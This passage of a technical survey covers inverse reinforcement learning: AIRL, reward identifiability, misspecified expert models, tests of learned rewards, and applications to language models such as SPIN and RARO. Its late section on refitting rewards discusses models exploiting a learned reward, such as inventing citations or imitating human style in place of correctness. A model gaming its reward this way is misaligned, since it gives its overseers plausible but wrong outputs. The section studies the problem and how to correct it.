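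Asking people to compare short pieces of behaviour can also help. In theory, if their errors occur exactly as the standard comparison model assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. Comparing the walk from A to R with doing nothing would reveal $c$ directly. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the form of the errors. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of preference, so they contain less information about the size of the reward.

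### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) tries to remove the shaping within a single environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the discriminator of Finn and colleagues, which classifies whole trajectories. They found that it trained poorly because its estimates varied too much, so they applied the same idea to single steps:

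$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward that the algorithm will keep, and $h$ is a potential that it will discard after training. Both are trainable functions. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy.
2. Train $D$ to distinguish the expert's transitions from the policy's.
3. Improve the policy with the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$.

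As in Finn and colleagues' version, step 3 amounts to the forward problem with an entropy term, here with $f$ as the reward.

When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs $1/2$ everywhere, which means that $f = \log\pi_E(a|s)$. If $f$ could be any function of state and action, the result would again be the expert's policy in another notation. The division into $g$ and $h$ is meant to prevent this. With deterministic dynamics and a true reward $r(s)$, the soft Bellman equation gives $\log\pi_E(a|s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Setting this equal to $f$ and rearranging gives

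$$g(s) - h(s) - r(s) + V(s) = \gamma\big(V(s') - h(s')\big).$$

The left side doesn't depend on $s'$, so $V - h$ must be the same for every state that can follow $s$. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if they can follow the same state. If a chain of links joins every pair of states, $V - h$ is constant everywhere, and so is $g - r$, which means the algorithm has found the true reward up to a constant.

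This recovery theorem needs all of the following:

- The expert is soft-optimal, and training finds the best possible $f$.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does $g$.
- A chain of links joins all the states.

The route problem fails the last condition if each cell has its own reward. After taking "short", the robot crosses two grass cells with no choice in between, so only their total reward affects its behaviour. AIRL could put $-2.12$ on the first cell and zero on the second. If the city then built a path that joined the route at the second cell, the recovered reward would include no penalty for crossing the grass there.

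Fu and colleagues also give a version of the argument for random dynamics. Cao and colleagues object that its conditions on the available actions are imprecise and, on some readings, too weak. For example, if there is only one action and every transition is possible, all states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice and so reveals nothing about the reward. Their corrected version requires either deterministic dynamics or, in each state, at least as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as there are possible next states. The reward is then recoverable if and only if all the states are linked. They also point out that a reward on states alone may not exist for a given expert, because it must satisfy one equation per state-action pair with only one unknown per state.

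### AIRL's transfer experiments

In the first test, Fu and colleagues generated small random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward when it learned a reward on states alone, but learned a shaped version of it when the reward could also depend on actions. The researchers then changed the transition probabilities and trained new policies on each learned reward. The policies trained on the state-only reward were optimal, while those trained on the other were only slightly better than acting at random. Both versions used the same algorithm, so this is good evidence that the restriction on $g$ made the difference.

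The second test was a maze whose opening moved from one side to the other after training. No method except the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action version had learned to reward the old path, which a wall now blocked.

In the third, a four-legged ant learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, transferred without retraining, scored $-59$. This shows that the old gait didn't suit the new body, which is a point against copying policies but not a test of GAIL's reward. The trajectory version of Finn and colleagues' method scored about $-44$, but it had also performed poorly on the original tasks, so its failure here is weak evidence about shaping.

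The ant result is therefore a partial success, with about 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. Zeng and colleagues' state-only reward reached about 59% in their own test on a disabled ant. A state-only reward can also reduce performance in the original environment. On the half-cheetah, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840, perhaps because the restricted reward can't penalize effort.

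Fu and colleagues also note that a reward that changes throughout training may stop discouraging mistakes that an earlier policy had already unlearned, so a new policy trained on the final version can make them again. They reduced this problem by training the discriminator on samples from the last 20 rounds instead of only the latest.

### When the expert does not fit the model

All of these results assume that the expert chooses actions in the way the algorithm supposes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens otherwise. Let $B(r)$ be the policy that the algorithm expects from someone with reward $r$, and $B'(r)$ the policy such a person really follows. With unlimited data, the algorithm finds a reward $\hat r$ for which

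$$B(\hat r) = B'(r^*),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. One standard for success is that $\hat r$ ranks all policies in the same order as $r^*$. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards do this exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and changes that preserve the average reward of each state-action pair.

A model of the expert that gives a good answer when it is correct therefore still gives one when it is wrong if, and only if, the real expert acts, for every reward, as the assumed expert would under an equivalent reward. This condition is narrow, but a wrong temperature meets it because it changes only the scale of the learned reward.

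An algorithm that assumes the wrong discount factor can recover a reward with the wrong sign. Suppose an expert can cross one grass cell now, or take a detour and cross two cells with the next move. The expert's reward is $-1$ per grass cell, and it multiplies rewards by 0.4 for each step of delay. The options are worth $-1$ and $0.4 \times (-2) = -0.8$, so a soft-optimal expert chooses the two cells 55% of the time. If the algorithm assumes no discounting, this looks like a slight preference for more grass, and the only reward per cell $\theta$ that fits is $+0.2$. That value reproduces the expert's choice probabilities exactly, even though the expert dislikes grass.

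Mistaken beliefs about the dynamics can do the same. Suppose one track always crosses one grass cell, and another crosses none if a gate is open and four if it is shut. The gate is open half the time, but the expert believes it is open 90% of the time and so expects to cross 0.4 cells on that track. With a reward of $-1$ per cell, the expert takes the gated track 65% of the time. An algorithm that assumes the expert knows the true odds infers a reward of $\theta = +0.6$ per cell.

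Information missing from the demonstrations causes a subtler error. Suppose an expert crosses grass only when the path is flooded, which happens on 30% of days, and the demonstrations don't record flooding. In a choice between one grass cell and none, the algorithm infers $\theta = \log(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$. The sign is right, but the learner crosses the grass on 30% of dry days, when the expert never would. More demonstrations wouldn't correct this, because they would show the same 30% rate.

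One reply is to improve the model of the expert. Skalse and Abate cite researchers, including Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who have added human biases to the model by hand. They also cite others, including Shah and colleagues, who have tried to learn the model from data. In the impatience example, for example, an algorithm that uses the correct discount factor of 0.4 recovers $\theta = -1$ exactly. Wei and colleagues' BM-IRL, which estimates the expert's beliefs about the dynamics, could in principle correct the error about the gate.

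But a more accurate model of the expert can give a less accurate reward. If the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.6, which is closer to the truth than 1, it infers $\theta = +1$, a larger error than before. Learning the expert's bias from the same demonstrations also creates an ambiguity, because an expert who dislikes grass and tends to choose well behaves exactly like one who enjoys grass and tends to choose badly. Ruling out the second explanation requires evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as the expert's behaviour on tasks where the researcher already knows the reward.

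Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a fully correct model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains, so the practical question is how large an error in that model a method can tolerate. Their framework classifies a learned reward as either equivalent to the true one or not. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), addresses how much the two rewards differ.

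### Testing a learned reward

No single test covers all of these problems. The table lists four common ones and a failure that each can miss.

| Test | What it needs | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of held-out demonstrations | More data from the same expert | A reward with the wrong sign that predicts the expert's choices |
| Learner's return under the true reward | The true reward | A good policy whose reward is useless elsewhere |
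| Retraining after the dynamics change | A second environment and a way to score the result | Errors that this particular change doesn't expose |
| Distance between the learned and true rewards | The true reward | Large errors in rare but important states |

Held-out likelihood is the only one of the four that researchers can always use on real people or animals, and it tests only the first claim. In the impatience example, $\theta = +0.2$ correctly predicts that the expert will choose the two cells 55% of the time, so held-out data from the same park would not reveal the mistake, however much was collected. The learner's return would not reveal it either, because the learner copies the expert. Planning again without the noise would, since a strictly optimal robot with this reward always chooses more grass.

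Retraining is the most direct test of the second claim, but its result applies only to the change the researchers made. If they closed the grass-free route, the reward with a bonus of $c$ at R would pass the test, because the robot would still have to leave R and incur the charge, but the same reward would fail if trips could end at R. A poor score is hard to interpret, because the reward may be correct but difficult for the reinforcement learning algorithm to learn from. The score of another policy trained on the true reward, as Fu and colleagues did with the ant, is a fairer standard than a perfect score.

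Reward distances avoid retraining by comparing the two reward functions directly. Plain subtraction doesn't work, because the two rewards in the route problem can differ by any $c$ and still produce the same behaviour. A useful distance first has to remove differences due to shaping and scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites STARC, a general framework for such comparisons. But a distance that ignores all shaping would treat those two rewards as identical, so it wouldn't show what happens when trips can end at R.

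The three tests that rely on the true reward have a further weakness because researchers mostly run them in simulation, with experts they made themselves. Fu and colleagues, for example, used a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Such an expert has no human biases or private information, so it fits the algorithm's assumptions unusually well. Skalse and Abate note that human demonstrations differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions. Recovering the reward of a simulated ant is therefore an easier test than recovering that of a person, whose true reward nobody can look up.

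## The loop applied to language models

The demonstrations for a language model are often responses written by people, and the reward behind them is unknown. Developers usually train the model on these responses by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each one. Several research groups have instead tried to learn a reward from them.

### Text as a decision process

| IRL term | Language-model equivalent |
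|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | The next token (a word or part of one) |
| Transition | Add the token to the text, with no element of chance |
| Demonstrations | Responses written by people or by a stronger model |
| Behavioural cloning | Supervised fine-tuning |

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax. If the logits play the part of action-values, SFT is already a form of maximum-likelihood IRL, as Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, proved. This is the same equivalence with cloning that appeared for IQ-Learn with an unrestricted $Q$. They then read off a reward for each token from the logits $f$ of the finished model:

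$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \max_{a'} f(s',a').$$

The total for a response is a constant minus the sum of the gaps between each chosen token's logit and the highest logit at that point. The response with the highest total is therefore the one that always takes the token with the highest logit. So the reward contains no information about the expert that the SFT model lacked, but it can score responses to prompts that have no demonstration. Hao and colleagues used it to train on a million extra lines of film dialogue. The model's BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human replies, rose from 3.69 to 4.30. Training on the model's own replies to those lines gave 3.73.

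*Beyond Imitation* (2025) likewise recovers a reward for each token from an SFT model, then uses it for reinforcement learning on the original demonstrations. Both methods resemble CSIL, which also takes its reward from a behaviour-cloned policy.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the reward do more work by penalising its size, as IQ-Learn does. Their loss for each recorded token is

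$$-\log\pi(a|s) + \lambda\,\big(\log\pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

The first term is ordinary SFT, and the bracket is the implied reward. Adding a constant to all the logits at a state doesn't change the probabilities, so SFT alone leaves that constant free. The penalty removes most of this freedom by tying the value of each state to the value of the next.

On models of up to 3 billion parameters, this gave small gains over SFT in summarising and solving maths problems, and made responses more varied. Mixing in text that the model wrote during training increased variety further but barely improved the scores. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a model that writes from left to right can't delete a bad token, so it has less to gain from practising recovery than a car, which can steer back after drifting.

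### The penalty for leaving a reference model

Many other methods put the reward on the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample responses from the current model.
2. Change the reward so that demonstrations score higher relative to the samples.
3. Improve the model under this reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training.

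The forward problem in step 3 is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

For a single prompt, this rearranges in the same way as the entropy-regularised problem:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi\,\Big\|\,\tfrac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\Big),$$

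where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence on the right is smallest, at zero, when

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The learned reward therefore describes only how the expert differs from the reference model. Suppose that in the route problem the reference robot takes the two-cell, one-cell and grass-free routes 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, matching the expert's average of 0.4 grass cells requires a reward of $-0.58$ per cell, instead of $-1.06$. If someone used this reward with a reference that chose routes at random, the robot would average 0.63 grass cells.

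*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines this forward problem with the likelihood of the demonstrations to form a two-level problem. The gradient of the outer problem is again the expert's average reward gradient minus the learner's, here divided by $\beta$.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, explains that this problem has the same objective as SFT but also requires the model to be optimal for some reward. As with IQ-Learn, this requirement has an effect only if something limits the reward.

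An example from Li and colleagues shows the effect of such a limit. The reference model assigns equal probability to three possible responses, and the only demonstration is the third. SFT gives that response a probability of 100%. If rewards must lie between 0 and $2\beta$, the two-level solution gives it 79%, and the other two share the rest. Without the limit, its probability would move towards 100% under the two-level solution as well.

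### Self-play fine-tuning

Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the language model can serve as its own reward model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, used this idea in a method called SPIN. In each iteration, the current model $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to every prompt in the dataset. Training then minimises

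$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\!\Big(1+\exp\Big[-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\Big)\Big]\Big),$$

where $y$ is the demonstration. The result replaces $\pi_t$ as both the reference and the source of new responses. Chen, Deng and colleagues chose this logistic loss because a linear one would let the gap between the two responses grow forever.

SPIN begins each iteration in the same direction as SFT. At that point $\pi = \pi_t$, so every pair has the same weight in the gradient. The average gradient of a model's log-probabilities over its own samples is zero, because probabilities must add up to 1, so only the demonstration term remains. The methods differ once the model has changed and the stored responses are out of date, because SPIN then also pushes probability away from the old model's responses.

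SPIN used 50,000 demonstrations to raise the average score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 58.14 to 63.16 on six benchmarks. The demonstrations came from a dataset already used for Zephyr's SFT, and more SFT on that dataset either brought no improvement or lowered the scores.

Li and colleagues got a smaller gain from SPIN in their own runs, from 59.48 to 61.02 after two iterations. They also tested a generalisation of SPIN that collects new samples more often. It scored 61.03 with the same number of training passes and ten rounds of sampling.

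### Explicit rewards from demonstrations

SPIN has no separate reward, so it can't train on prompts without demonstrations, as *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) points out. A separate reward model makes this possible and also avoids the need for human comparisons of responses, which the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as noisy and expensive.

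Li and colleagues trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters and used it to improve a language model with 1.4 billion. Their demonstrations were the 10,000 examples in a larger dataset that an existing reward model, Beaver, scored highest. The improved model scored higher than one trained by SFT on the same demonstrations, but Beaver also assigned those scores. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn from examples what Beaver scores highly, but it is weaker evidence that the method can learn what people prefer.

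Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward to a small set of features of the whole response. Their method, PARED, trains a small classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's own samples using only those features, so a developer can check what the reward favours. They report improvements from using the reward to choose among several responses and for reinforcement learning, whether or not the model had been through SFT. The missing-feature problem also applies to PARED.

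### Reasoning without an answer checker

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models' reasoning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Essays and poems have no such checker, although good examples are plentiful. These examples usually show only the finished answer $a$ and not the reasoning $z$ that led to it. To maximise the likelihood of an answer, SFT would have to add up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that could produce it:

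$$\pi(a|q) = \sum_z \pi(a,z|q).$$

That sum has far too many terms to compute. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids it with a reward that depends only on the question $q$ and the answer. The model can then find its own reasoning by trial and error.

The first design for RARO used a critic, itself a reasoning language model, to judge whether a single answer came from the expert. The model earned a reward when the critic judged that its answer did. Training became unstable as the model improved, because the critic ended up guessing and the reward became 0 or 1 at random. The final version of RARO gives the critic an expert answer and a model answer to the same question and adds the option of a tie, which earns the model a fixed reward. The same network serves as both model and critic, and the critic also trains on stored answers from earlier rounds so that it can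 still detect old mistakes.

Cai and colleagues compared RARO with SFT and two other methods that use no checker. They report gains of 13.7% in accuracy on Countdown, a game of combining four numbers to make 24, and 8.2% on a set of mathematics problems. On Countdown, RARO came close to reinforcement learning with a checker. In poetry, its win rate against the expert poems was 19.1% higher than the baselines', with GPT-5 as the judge. However, the pairwise critic needs an expert answer to every question, so RARO can't train on new prompts as a method with an explicit reward can.

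### Estimating the outer gradient in two-level training

Li and colleagues' outer gradient is simple because the term for the policy's response to a change in the reward drops out, as it did for the soft-optimal learner. In other two-level problems, the algorithm has to estimate that response.

Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, do this by implicit differentiation. Let $J(\theta,w)$ be the inner objective for reward parameters $\theta$ and policy parameters $w$. At the inner solution $w^*$, the gradient $\nabla_w J$ is zero, and it must stay zero when $\theta$ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

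$$\nabla^2_{ww}J\;\frac{dw^*}{d\theta} = -\nabla^2_{w\theta}J,$$

a system of linear equations for the policy's response.

As a simple case, suppose the data have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the reward for predicting $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$ is $-u(\hat y-y)^2$, and the entropy weight is $\lambda$. The best Gaussian policy then has variance $\lambda/(2u)$. The likelihood is highest when this variance equals $\sigma^2$, so the best reward has $u = \lambda/(2\sigma^2)$, and the penalty is weaker when the data are noisier.

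Benechehab and colleagues didn't test language models. When they predicted a simulated robot's movements from expert data, the two-level method had a mean squared error of 1.76, compared with 5.39 for ordinary maximum likelihood. But its negative log-likelihood, which the outer level is supposed to minimise, was higher, at 2.08 compared with 0.49.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues avoid second derivatives, which take a great deal of computation for large models. They train two policies at once, one to maximise the reward and the other to maximise the reward minus $\kappa$ times the outer loss. The difference between the two policies' average reward gradients, divided by $\kappa$, estimates the part of the outer gradient that comes from the policy's response.

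In the route problem with outer loss $\tfrac12(\mu - 0.4)^2$ and $\theta = -0.6$, the two policies average 0.6223 and 0.6105 grass cells when $\kappa = 0.1$. This gives a gradient estimate of 0.117, compared with the true value of 0.125. Reducing $\kappa$ to 0.01 brings the estimate to 0.124, but dividing by a smaller $\kappa$ also magnifies any sampling noise.

### Does refitting the reward correct exploits?

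The earlier comparison with RLHF mentioned an argument for the loop, which is that it can repair a reward that the model has learned to exploit. If the expert cites two studies per response and the model learns to cite ten, for example, the next outer update lowers the reward for citations. The argument has four premises:

1. Training finds the outputs that the current reward overrates.
2. Those outputs appear in the samples for the next update.
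3. The demonstrations contain fewer of them.
4. The reward family can represent what is wrong with them.

The fourth is the weakest. If the reward counts only citations, the loop stops when the model cites two studies, even if it invented both.

In the most direct test, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues trained a small language model to write happy tweets, using a rule-based sentiment analyser in place of human judges. Their two-level method did substantially better than standard RLHF with a frozen reward. It also did better than a method that kept refitting the reward but ignored how the policy responds to it, so the improvement may not come from refitting alone. The test used comparisons instead of demonstrations, and the analyser that supplied the preferences also measured the results.

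Evidence from demonstrations is weaker. Li and colleagues fitted their explicit reward only once, before training the language model, so their results don't test refitting. RARO updates its critic throughout training, but its gains over SFT also come from letting the model generate its own reasoning.

The main objection is that a reward trained to separate demonstrations from samples may learn to detect who wrote the text. Suppose 80% of expert answers and 60% of the model's are correct, 95% of expert answers and 5% of the model's have a human-sounding style, and style and correctness are independent. If the reward is the ideal critic's probability that an answer came from the expert, a correct answer without that style gets 0.07 and an incorrect one gets 0.03. Being correct therefore raises the model's reward much less than adopting a human-sounding style would.

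Refitting can help with this too. Once the model has copied the style, style no longer separates the two sources, and refitting gives rewards of 0.57 for correct answers and 0.33 for incorrect ones. But if the model can never copy the style exactly, the critic can keep using style to tell the sources apart, and the reward for correctness stays weak.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that their learned rewards had a rank correlation of 0.64 with word overlap in summaries but only 0.17 with correctness in maths. This would be expected if the reward mostly tracked surface features, although they suggest that correctness is harder to learn because it depends on a short part of the response. RARO's gains in maths are evidence against the objection, because copying an expert's style doesn't make an answer correct. Its poetry results are less informative, since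 GPT-5 might respond to the same surface features as the critic.

### Cost compared with supervised fine-tuning

| Method | Computation | Result compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Wulfmeier and colleagues, recorded data only | Updates take 4% to 44% longer than SFT | Slightly better scores, more varied text |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues, with new samples | About 3 to 5 times as long as SFT | Similar scores to the row above, still more varied text |
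| SPIN and its generalisation | One round of SFT plus generating the responses | 37.35 and 37.36 against 37.27 |
| Li and colleagues, explicit reward | Two rounds of SFT plus generation, and a second model | Higher Beaver score |

The scores in the third row are benchmark averages for a 1.4-billion-parameter model after two passes through the same data. A difference of 0.09 points is too small to justify the extra computation. SPIN's larger gains on Zephyr came after SFT had stopped helping, so more SFT on the same data probably wouldn't have matched them.

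None of these comparisons gives SFT the same total computation, including text generation, as the method it is compared with. Cai and colleagues gave RARO and its baselines the same data, but SFT doesn't have to generate answers or run a critic during training. The extra computation is still easiest to justify for RARO, because its demonstrations leave out the reasoning, and SFT on finished answers can't supply it.
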